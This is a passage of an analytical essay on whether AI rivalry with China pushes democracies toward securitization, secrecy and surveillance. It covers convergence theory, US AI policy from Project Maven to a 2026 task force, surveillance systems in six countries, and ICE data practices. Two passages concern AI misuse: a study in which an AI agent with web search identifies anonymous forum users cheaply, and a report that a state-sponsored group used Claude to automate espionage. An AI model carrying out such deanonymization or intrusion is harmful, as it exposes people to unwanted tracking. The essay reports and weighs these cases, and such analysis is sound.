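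The British sociologist John Goldthorpe raised a related objection about social inequality in 1964. He argued that the market largely determined what different kinds of work were worth in the West, while Soviet leaders used pay, promotion and education as political tools and could change them when their aims changed. Two countries might therefore have similar rankings of occupations for different reasons. Later research gave convergence theorists mixed support. A comparison of some sixty nations found that people ranked the prestige of occupations in much the same order everywhere, but this was true of undeveloped societies as well as industrial ones. Robert Erikson and colleagues, including Goldthorpe, studied movement between classes in England, France and Sweden and found little sign of convergence even among these three capitalist democracies.

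Soviet officials rejected convergence theory outright. In June 1963 Leonid Ilyichev, the party's secretary for ideology, called it "social demagogy". The economist Seva Khavina attacked it in a leading Soviet journal the same month, as Zweynert recounts in *Shestidesyatniki Economics, the Idea of Convergence, and Perestroika*. Khavina mainly objected that Western theorists equated shareholding and state ownership under capitalism with socialist ownership. The party also had a practical reason to object. Its claim to power rested partly on the sacrifices that industrialization required, and convergence theorists were suggesting that the success of industrialization had made the party unnecessary.

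### Prediction and outcome

The two systems did not converge on a midpoint. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Until its final years, the Soviet state still banned most private business and directed production with targets for physical output. Rosefielde adds that the apparent convergence of Soviet and Western growth rates that had impressed people in the 1960s proved illusory.

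The collapse did not bear out the prediction of the economist Walt Rostow that communism would wither in an age of mass consumption, because Soviet citizens never reached that age. In a passage on sakharov.space, Sakharov described an economy that had stopped growing and explained that managers in a bureaucratic system did not use new technology because they gained nothing from it. Technology may well have required a different organization, as Galbraith thought, but the Soviet state failed to provide one and fell behind. Brzezinski and Huntington were also wrong about how the system would end, since they expected the party to stay in control unless a succession struggle paralyzed it.

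Convergence theory also had some influence on the events it was meant to predict. Zweynert shows that Soviet economists kept the idea alive through the 1970s by writing about it as critics, and that a Russian edition of Galbraith's book appeared two years after the original. Several of these economists later advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Leonid Abalkin, the most politically influential of them, cited Galbraith in the late 1980s to argue that the classical market was no longer a suitable model. He hoped to add a "socialist market" without changing the basis of Soviet society. The reforms failed disastrously, and by 1990 one Soviet writer was comparing the combination of the two systems to uniting "ice and fire".

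From the late 1970s, China's leaders introduced markets and private business while the Communist Party kept its monopoly of power. James K. Galbraith (2020), in *Convergence Theory and Contemporary Trends*, reports that when he went to advise Chinese planners in the early 1990s, they already knew his father's books from unauthorized translations. He names Germany, Japan, South Korea and China as the countries whose industry still largely follows his father's model, which lies between free markets and rigid planning. Galbraith may be biased in his father's favor, but his list of three democracies and a one-party state suggests that countries with different political systems can organize industry in similar ways.

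South Korea is the best example for those who expect economic development to lead to democracy. It industrialized under authoritarian governments and became a democracy in the late 1980s, so development can come before political freedom and perhaps help bring it about. But it doesn't always do so, since China has industrialized without becoming a democracy.

Western countries moved toward the middle for a while, then partly moved back. By about 1970, as Time observed, Americans had accepted a level of regulation and public welfare that an earlier generation would have found unthinkable. France and other European countries practiced "indicative planning", in which the state sets targets to guide private firms. Governments later abandoned most of this planning, and in the 1980s many sold state companies. Galbraith's reputation in Moscow peaked just as his ideas were going out of fashion in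 the United States. Throughout, the established Western democracies kept competitive elections and independent courts.

### Mutual drift and one-sided drift

The sociologist Alex Inkeles later tried to save convergence theory by treating the parts of a society separately. He distinguished methods of production from political control, for example, because the two can change at different speeds or even in opposite directions. The Cold War record supports him. Countries with similar economic practices could have very different politics: China kept one-party rule after its market reforms, and postwar France combined state planning with capitalism and remained a democracy. So if the US government now directs investment in chips somewhat as China's does, that alone is a poor reason to expect American courts or elections to weaken.

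The record is less helpful on the fear that democracies will become more like autocracies. Most convergence theorists expected democracies to adopt more planning and common ownership while keeping their freedoms, and communist states to make the political concessions. Today's fear is that rivalry will lead democracies to make those concessions, whereas Tinbergen and Kerr expected learning and industrialization to drive convergence. The Soviet Union's failure to liberalize as it industrialized is therefore little evidence of how a democracy behaves under pressure from a rival.

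Brzezinski and Huntington came closer to the present worry. They thought competition with the United States helped Soviet rulers justify mobilizing their people. They also expected international pressure to push the American government, whichever party was in power, to manage more of national life and to "manage" the news. But they trusted Congress and a wide range of organized interests to keep this within limits.

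AI also differs from the technology these writers had in mind. A steel mill affected politics only indirectly, by changing how people worked and lived, whereas a government can use AI for surveillance. The link between technology and political control is therefore much more direct than in Galbraith's argument.

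## How did AI become a national security matter?

Democratic governments allow themselves more secrecy, spending and executive discretion over national security than over most other subjects, so it matters whether officials treat AI as a national security issue. Scholars of international relations call the process of turning an issue into a security matter "securitization". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually someone with authority, makes a "securitizing move" by claiming that there is a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim, which lets the speaker take measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed.

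Securitization theory does not assess whether a danger is real. Successful securitization shows only that the speaker was persuasive, according to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They add that officials who describe a threat name an enemy and ask for exceptional measures, while those who describe a risk point to conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precautions. Many proposals for governing AI need neither kind of language. For example, aircraft and drug makers already have to report test results to regulators, and a similar rule for AI developers would be normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think government control of every AI system above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

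In a reasoned response to a real threat, officials give evidence of the danger and choose a measure that would reduce it, and courts and legislators can review and end that measure. Securitization lets officials skip some of these steps, even when the danger is real. Security agencies have a particular advantage here because, as *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out, they can classify information and so control how others understand the threat. The audience may then have to accept a claim that it cannot check.

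### From Project Maven to the chip controls

The American military began a major AI program shortly before China announced its national plan. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven to identify objects in drone video with machine learning. Work's memo argued that the Pentagon had to adopt AI faster to stay ahead of increasingly capable adversaries, but Maven's first task was to support the campaign against the Islamic State. The project also needed engineers from the technology industry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes years of mutual distrust between Silicon Valley, which pushed ahead with AI for consumers, and the Pentagon, which kept buying large weapons through a slow bureaucracy. Google worked on Maven but chose not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company,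 later took over much of the work.

Three months after Maven began, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. Companies soon used these fears. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

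Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence the same year, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair and Work as vice chair. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition and recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial AI companies and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, but remained well short of a fivefold rise. Palantir and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, had pressed for more spending, and both won large defense contracts.

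In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The department said it acted because China could use the chips to develop weapons, improve military planning and commit human rights abuses. Transformer traces the policy partly to people who had moved between think tanks, the commission and the White House, including Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission.

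The controls let officials block sales by private companies, including some foreign ones that used American technology, without having to declare an emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already exempted such rules from the public notice and comment that most federal regulations require, and from most court review. An ordinary statute therefore already allowed the exceptional treatment described in Buzan and colleagues' theory, and officials only had to decide that AI chips belonged under it. Some later scholars of securitization expect this, and pay more attention to routine bureaucratic work than to dramatic speeches.

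The claimed danger grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some Biden officials came to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, might arrive soon and suddenly. They feared the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. On that view, a Chinese lead would be far worse than better Chinese weapons, because the United States might never catch up.

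### From the 2024 memorandum to the intelligence-led task force

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 ordered defense and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI more quickly, within certain limits, and to protect American AI companies from foreign spies. In its entry *National Security Memorandum on AI*, the AI policy database AGORA classifies it as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. A president cannot appropriate money by memorandum, so the memorandum mainly changed how agencies used their existing authority and budgets. The next month, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended the far more exceptional step of creating a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AGI.

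Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, but kept the argument about China. His administration opened its AI Action Plan, published that July, by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. Glickman, Kak and Myers West (2026) note in *The Great AI Grift* that Trump had already named human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the purposes of this dominance. In the plan, the administration promised fewer regulations, faster approval of data centers and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. It also discouraged states from regulating AI.

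AI companies had asked for much of this in the same terms. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government, according to Transformer, and cited the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such language turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival.

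The national security argument did not always persuade Congress. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the moratorium's supporters had warned about China. In Buzan and colleagues' terms, the securitizing move had failed with one audience, the Senate. In December 2025 Trump tried instead to discourage state AI laws by executive order, which did not require Congress's approval.

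Washington was also treating AI models as security goods. The Loop's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* observes that the United States has reclassified its AI companies' products as "dual-use", with both civilian and military purposes, but has not nationalized the companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models (Kahn, 2026). It relaxed the restriction about two weeks later.

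On October 4, 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House a few days earlier. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) reports that the group will coordinate federal policy to keep the United States in the lead, and will consult companies, consumers and religious organizations. The task force answers to the president and the White House chief of staff.

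According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, Clayton will also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, an unusual assignment for an official whose main job is to oversee the intelligence agencies. But most of the known members of the Super Intelligence Force he leads hold civilian posts. They include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office, the vice president and the treasury secretary. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the last two. Clayton was a corporate lawyer and financial regulator before running the intelligence agencies, so Trump may have chosen him out of trust rather than because he considers AI an intelligence matter.

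### Studies of the language

It is hard to show that official language about AI became more threatening over these years. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 American texts, including government reports, scientists' statements and news articles, and labeled passages with thirty codes such as "regulation" and "militarization". They compared the National Security Commission's report, which mentions China 696 times, with Biden's 2023 executive order. Militarization made up 10.67 percent of the codes in the report and 1.60 percent in the order. For regulation, the figures were 3.34 and 20.32 percent.

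The later of those two documents uses milder language, probably more because of who wrote each text than because official language changed over time. A defense commission would naturally write more about armies than a White House order on civilian risks would. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspected that the first Trump administration preferred to speak of threats and the Biden administration of risks, but they had too few texts to be sure.

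In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts published by the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They looked for terms that appeared together within a span of fifteen words more often than chance would predict. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, where a single word covers both safety and security, it was "stability".

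Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for quite different things, which is some evidence against convergence, at least in writing. The American texts dealt largely with uses of AI in areas such as education, employment and finance. However, they included Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked, and the study treats the whole period as one.

The best evidence of change over time comes from newspapers and magazines. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four common frames used in writing about AI. Competition between countries was the most frequent, and by 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. The researchers suggest that foreign policy writing hardened between 2012 and 2015, before the Chinese plan, and that this may have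 influenced the general press. But more than 95 percent of articles about AI companies used none of the four frames, and many of these were plain financial reporting.

Later researchers may find official documents just as hard to classify. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), different AI models sorted 883 policy documents by subject. Their classifications differed mainly on whether a document concerned national security or safety, and this was common for documents on cybersecurity. A count of "national security" policies could therefore rise only because officials had relabeled safety work.

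### The reply that the dangers are real

Many people who treat AI as a security matter would say that it really is one. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* argues that releases of new models are now national security events, and predicts that AI will transform weapons research and make new biological weapons easier to create. China's 2019 defense white paper anticipated "intelligent" warfare. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to automate most of a spying campaign against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them.

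Securitization theory is compatible with all of this, since Buzan and colleagues accepted that features of a threat make some claims easier to believe than others. *High vs. Low AGI* adds that describing AI as a security matter will become more accurate if AI comes closer to giving one side a decisive military advantage. A critic who calls every mention of China a pretext is also mistaken.

But the reply justifies some policies much better than others. Restrictions on chips could plausibly slow Chinese military computing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of requiring AI companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, which would also keep those models from criminals and terrorists. It is much harder to see how looser copyright rules would protect against cyberattacks. Defenders of looser rules can say that stronger AI companies make a stronger country, but that argument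 would support almost any favor to the industry. Dangerous capabilities are also a reason to test models before release, whoever builds them, and testing may slow the race.

Sources also disagree about whether China is racing toward AGI at all. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one national effort. On the other hand, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a trillion-yuan investment plan by the Bank of China and official advice to Chinese AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to join a race if American officials convince it that one is under way. Chinese hackers and military planners are a threat in either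 case, but the fear of permanent Chinese dominance depends much more on whether China is racing toward AGI.

### Was AI rivalry the cause?

The National Security Commission on AI, the chip controls and the 2024 memorandum all came after China's plan, so they could have been responses to it. Project Maven came before it, and the law behind the chip controls grew out of a wider concern about China's acquisition of American technology. AI rivalry therefore added to an existing conflict.

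The reasons Biden's officials gave are unusually informative because they do not look like a pretext. In public, the officials often discussed ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the news site Axios, quoted by Transformer, reported that they said privately that every move was meant to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The report relies on background conversations, but it suggests that their concern about China was sincere, and the export controls are consistent with that.

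The Trump administration's actions fit less well. It has used the same rivalry to justify selling American AI technology widely, and in 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that the administration also kept the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms off a trade blacklist, apparently to avoid raising tensions, around the time it restricted Anthropic's models. An administration could sincerely believe that America wins by making the world depend on its technology, but if the same goal can justify both withholding chips and selling them, it explains little on its own about why the administration chose either.

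Comparing policy areas gives some support to rivalry as an explanation. In June 2026, the executive branch restricted two frontier models on its own authority, while child-safety rules for chatbots were still going through Congress, with ordinary bargaining among senators, the House and the White House. The technology was similar, but Congress was less involved the more a question touched national security. This evidence is weaker because the second Trump administration has also centralized power in many areas unrelated to AI.

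### How far allies followed

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites the government's announcement, whose title was about tackling "AI security risks to unleash growth". The institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The change was modest, because the institute had already worked on weapons and cyberattacks and the new name gave it no power to make companies cooperate.

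American influence may explain the timing better than a British race with China. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. The American government later renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name without adding "security".

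The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and member governments widened the exemption, which in the original draft covered only military systems. These facts explain the exemption better than rivalry with China does. The exemption matters for civil liberties because it leaves AI used by intelligence services outside the Act. The Act does apply if the police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement.

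European lawmakers exempted national security and regulated civilian AI in detail, while American officials have increasingly used national security as a reason to shape civilian policy, including what U.S. states may regulate and who may use a commercial model.

Rivalry had a clearer, though indirect, effect on the Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the world's most important chipmaking equipment. Both tightened their export controls in 2023 after American pressure. A bill called the MATCH Act would seek to bring allied controls even closer to American ones.

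The restrictions on Anthropic's models showed allies that Washington could cut them off too. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed American recognition of AI's dangers but called the decision "in some regards strictly nationalist". Leaders at the G7 summit that month reportedly discussed a "trusted access" scheme to guarantee their countries the use of advanced models. The restrictions reportedly created an opportunity for the French company Mistral, which offers open-weight models that customers can run themselves without American permission.

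## Are democracies adopting AI surveillance, and is rivalry the reason?

Domestic surveillance affects a democracy's own citizens, unlike export controls, which mostly affect foreign buyers. Governments have long recorded more than their staff could review, so most recordings went unexamined. AI removes much of this limit because software can now transcribe speech, match faces to names and search the results at little cost. Surveillance that was legal but impractical can therefore become routine without any change in the law.

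A police officer on a park bench can usually listen to the people on the next bench without a warrant, because American law gives little protection to conversations that strangers can overhear. That rule did limited harm when listening took up an officer's whole afternoon. But suppose a city ran 1,000 street microphones around the clock. They would record 24,000 hours of sound a day, and listening to it all would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts. With AI, a small office could transcribe all of it and list everyone who mentioned a planned protest. Courts had little reason to consider this kind of surveillance until recently, but one might well decide that it differs from an officer's eavesdropping.

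Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how cheaply AI can now do another such task, identifying the people behind anonymous online accounts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles under their real names. They summarized each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess at nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

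At those rates, a government could process a million profiles for $1 million to $4 million and would get back about 74,000 wrong names. Accounts whose owners are trying to hide would be harder to identify than these. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, so AI mainly lowers the cost of identifying people.

### Location data for sale

Phone apps and online advertisers collect people's location data, which companies called data brokers sell. In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel told senators under oath that the bureau buys commercially available information (FedScoop, 2026). The purchases include location data collected through online ads, and Patel's predecessor had told Congress something different in 2023, according to The Washington Times (2026). Senator Tom Cotton defended the practice. Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart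 of American Surveillance* reports that Senator Ron Wyden called it a way around the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and thought it especially dangerous now that AI can comb through large amounts of private information.

The law has partly caught up with police surveillance technology. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search, which normally requires a warrant, when they demand a person's phone location history from a company. Police had asked Google which phones were near a robbed credit union in Virginia, and eventually received about two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). The majority rejected the government's arguments that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to share the data with Google.

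But the Court did not address government purchases of data. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that its reasoning should cover them, since it makes little sense for a constitutional right to depend on whether the government paid. They doubt that judges will settle this soon, because agencies buy data in secret and few people learn enough to sue. It is also unclear whether the ruling covers license plate readers and facial recognition, which track people in public. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, describes a Senate bill, still pending in August, that would limit purchases. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* reports that reformers had earlier failed to win similar limits during the fight over renewing a foreign intelligence surveillance law.

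Google was sometimes stricter than the courts. Lopez reports that it objected to 3,000 warrants that judges had signed, saying they were too broad, and that police did not pursue 2,500 of them. Google has since stopped keeping location histories on its own servers, so it no longer has them to hand over. A data broker has much less reason to resist, because it makes its money by selling data.

### Six systems in six countries

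Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, asked which features of AI systems help governments act in authoritarian ways, and whether those features depend on regime type. They expected large differences between democracies and autocracies. They chose six systems and followed each through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. Their sources included audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism.

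They looked for features that advanced any of six characteristics of authoritarianism. "Coercive capacity" is the executive's control over force and intimidation, and "accountability erosion" is the weakening of oversight. "Symbolic safeguards" are checks that exist but constrain no one. "Information control" includes invasive monitoring and manipulation of the news. "Anticipatory repression" means intimidating or detaining people before they act, and "boundary control" means excluding particular groups, especially minorities.

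| System | Where used | Purpose | Characteristics advanced, according to Sania and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety license plate cameras | United States | Policing | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain | Policing | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Boundary control |
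| Lavender | Gaza, by Israel | Identifying military targets | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards, boundary control |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments, later policing | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, information control, anticipatory repression |

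Sania and colleagues found enabling features in all six systems, in varying combinations, and concluded that regime type does not fully explain where they occur. One such feature is weak compliance with safeguards. Police who search Flock's data must record their reason, but many entries are so vague that an audit reveals little. Israel's military said that analysts checked Lavender's suggested targets, while investigative reports described checks of about 20 seconds to confirm that the target was male.

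A second example is the reuse of data that officials collected for another purpose. The Xinjiang platform uses utility and medical records. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay metro fares with one's face, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Some past protesters reported that police arrested them ahead of public holidays, when no protest had begun.

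A surveillance system can also be dangerous without central control. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and many belong to businesses and homeowners' associations. Informal sharing between these owners, local police and federal agencies can get around state laws on the data. Responsibility is spread so widely that the network is hard to regulate or shut down.

The study's results suggest that regime type matters more than its conclusion implies. Only the Chinese and Russian systems show information control and anticipatory repression, the features most directly tied to crushing opposition. The coding involves judgment, since a national network of license plate cameras could also count as invasive monitoring. The study also compares the features of systems without measuring how much damage they did, and an opaque search log in Texas is a very different harm from a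 detention order in Xinjiang.

Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials are confirmed to have shut down. Tests showed it wrongly flagged applicants who were not Dutch citizens more often than others and performed worse than the existing method. The city had tested it openly and published the results, so it had evidence for stopping. Lavender may also be out of use, but the other four are expanding.

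Six cases cannot represent all government AI. Sania and colleagues chose surveillance, predictive policing and information control systems, so it is unsurprising that they found worrying features in each. They did not examine features that might protect people. They also needed enough public documentation in English, which the most secretive systems would be the least likely to have, and they found particularly little about oversight of the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems.

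### The trade in surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, studied many more countries in less detail. They collected data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, chiefly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries. Chinese firms made 250 of these sales and American firms 215. They compared this trade with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to separate demand for surveillance from demand for new technology in general.

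By that comparison, China specializes in surveillance AI. It was about 47 percentage points more likely to sell the technology to a given country than its other advanced exports and other countries' trade would predict. Its sales also leaned toward autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 percentage points, while American sales did not. Yet among the hundred largest economies, the average mature democracy had imported surveillance AI in 18 deals, compared with 8.5 for the average autocracy or weak democracy, probably in part because it was richer.

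Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher, though this estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States.

They then compared the quality of each country's elections in the mid-2000s and around 2020, using an index that covers fairness, media bias, violence and election monitoring. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, elections got worse in those that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. A one-standard-deviation difference in these purchases was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 points. That is a large fall, because mature democracies scored on average only about 0.7 points higher than the other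 countries. Among 45 mature democracies, elections did not deteriorate in this way.

Beraja and colleagues think that governments seeking more control probably bought the technology and undermined elections as part of the same effort. They do not read the association between these purchases and the decline in weaker democracies as proof that cameras damaged elections. Purchases from American firms during unrest were associated with a similar but less certain decline, so the buyer's intentions may matter more than the seller's political system.

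The result for mature democracies is reassuring only about elections, because the index could stay the same even if citizens lost much of their privacy or police escaped oversight. The data also stop in 2021, before the recent expansion in American immigration enforcement. The main estimates cover imports from China, but the United States gets much of its surveillance technology from American companies such as Flock and Palantir.

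### What democracies have done since 2025

During a federal immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026, agents used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces and search for them in several government databases. The opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that the app turned immigration enforcement into a wider dragnet that also reached citizens. Minneapolis estimated that the operation led to 4,000 arrests, but that figure does not show how many depended on a face scan. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that by June, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to offer other agencies, possibly more than a thousand of them, a face-scanning app that checks immigration status.

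Federal agencies are also combining databases. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE analyzed voter data on a large scale and planned to move enriched election data into ELITE, a Palantir system used for enforcement. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine that show how ICE's files on individuals can also reach border screening. Some eligible voters may decide not to register if they expect immigration officers to search the information they give to election offices, so combining these databases could affect elections as well as privacy.

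Border Patrol units have used data to choose whom to stop. Cushing (2026), in *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units*, quotes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that the units analyze Americans' financial activity and pass names to local police. The police then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. As in Xinjiang, officials use patterns in data to pick people out before they have evidence of an offense, though a traffic stop is far milder than detention.

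License plate cameras have met more resistance. In November 2026, Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026) reported on an investigation that found ICE officers scanning plates at random despite the department's privacy limits, while the agency sought to extend its contract for nationwide plate data. Many cities do not want their cameras to contribute to such data. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports that Los Angeles police dropped their contract with the camera company in July, amid concern about access by federal immigration officials. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 214 cities and counties that have left Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. That is a small share of Flock's customers, and a city that cancels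 its contract cannot stop ICE from buying plate data elsewhere.

Thirteen British police forces use vans with live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist. The government expanded the program in 2025. Britain has no dedicated law on the technology, only a patchwork of guidance, and independent auditors found that officers had wide freedom to decide when its use was proportionate, according to Sania and colleagues. The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper, banning police from using live facial recognition in public places except for certain serious purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

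Democracies are therefore adopting the technology, and some American uses now resemble those in autocracies. But people outside the government can still find out and object more easily in democracies. A lawsuit revealed how ICE's records circulate, voters can press a city council to remove cameras, and the Supreme Court ruled against the police in *Chatrie*. These checks have worked better on cities than on federal agencies, which can buy data without asking a judge or a council.

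### Is competition with China behind it?

The timing does not point clearly to AI rivalry. International trade in surveillance AI was under way by 2008, nine years before China published its AI plan. The recent growth in American immigration surveillance followed the start of the AI race, but it also followed the return to office of a president who had campaigned on mass deportation, which explains it much more directly.

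Officials have mostly given domestic reasons. They cited public safety or law enforcement for four of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied. Amsterdam wanted to find welfare fraud, and Moscow said it wanted to speed up metro payments. A security crisis preceded the Flock, Lavender and Xinjiang systems. Neither this study nor the one on trade was designed to test whether AI rivalry was a motive, so its absence from their findings is only weak evidence against it. But the reported uses also fit a domestic explanation. Scanning faces in Minneapolis helps an agency find people to deport, and analyzing voter rolls may serve a political purpose, but neither obviously helps the United States compete with China.

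It is hard to judge how much surveillance has grown in areas exposed to the rivalry, such as AI laboratories, chip exports and foreign espionage, because much of it is secret. But the best-documented American expansion is in immigration enforcement, which has little to do with the AI race. Comparisons between countries also suggest that rivalry is not the main reason for adoption. British police and Dutch welfare officials tried similar tools, although their countries compete far less with China over AI than the United States does. In weaker democracies and autocracies, purchases of surveillance technology from China rose with unrest at home.

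Most of this evidence fits the explanation that governments of every kind want the same technology for their own purposes. Some of the American evidence also fits the explanation that leaders already want more power, because ICE has used immigration enforcement tools on voter data.

Rivalry may still contribute indirectly. American officials and technology executives have cited China when opposing regulation of AI, including facial recognition. If these arguments block limits on the technology, police and immigration agencies benefit, even though nobody had them in mind. The Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws could block state limits on facial recognition, though it would probably not affect laws such as Utah's, which generally requires a warrant for phone location searches.

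The race may also make surveillance cheaper. Lermen and colleagues used ordinary frontier models to identify people in their first experiment, not a specialized spying tool. Companies would have built such models for commercial customers anyway, but government support and the fear of falling behind China have probably brought them sooner. An immigration agency can then use these models even though it has no part in the race.

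## Does AI rivalry spread secrecy and emergency powers?

In early 2026 the American government declared Anthropic a risk to national security after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. Two federal courts then examined officials' reasons for the declaration, which courts rarely do when a government uses security powers. The case is therefore unusually good evidence on whether AI competition pushes a democracy toward exceptional measures.

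### The legal tools

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president collect information from industry, pay firms to expand production, and make companies accept government orders and fill them first. President Biden used the power to collect information in a 2023 executive order that made developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests. Trump later revoked the order.

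Forcing a company to supply an AI model on the government's terms would be a much bigger step, and the Act may not allow it. Under Commerce Department rules, a company can reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the company does not supply. An AI developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model retrained without limits is an item it does not supply.

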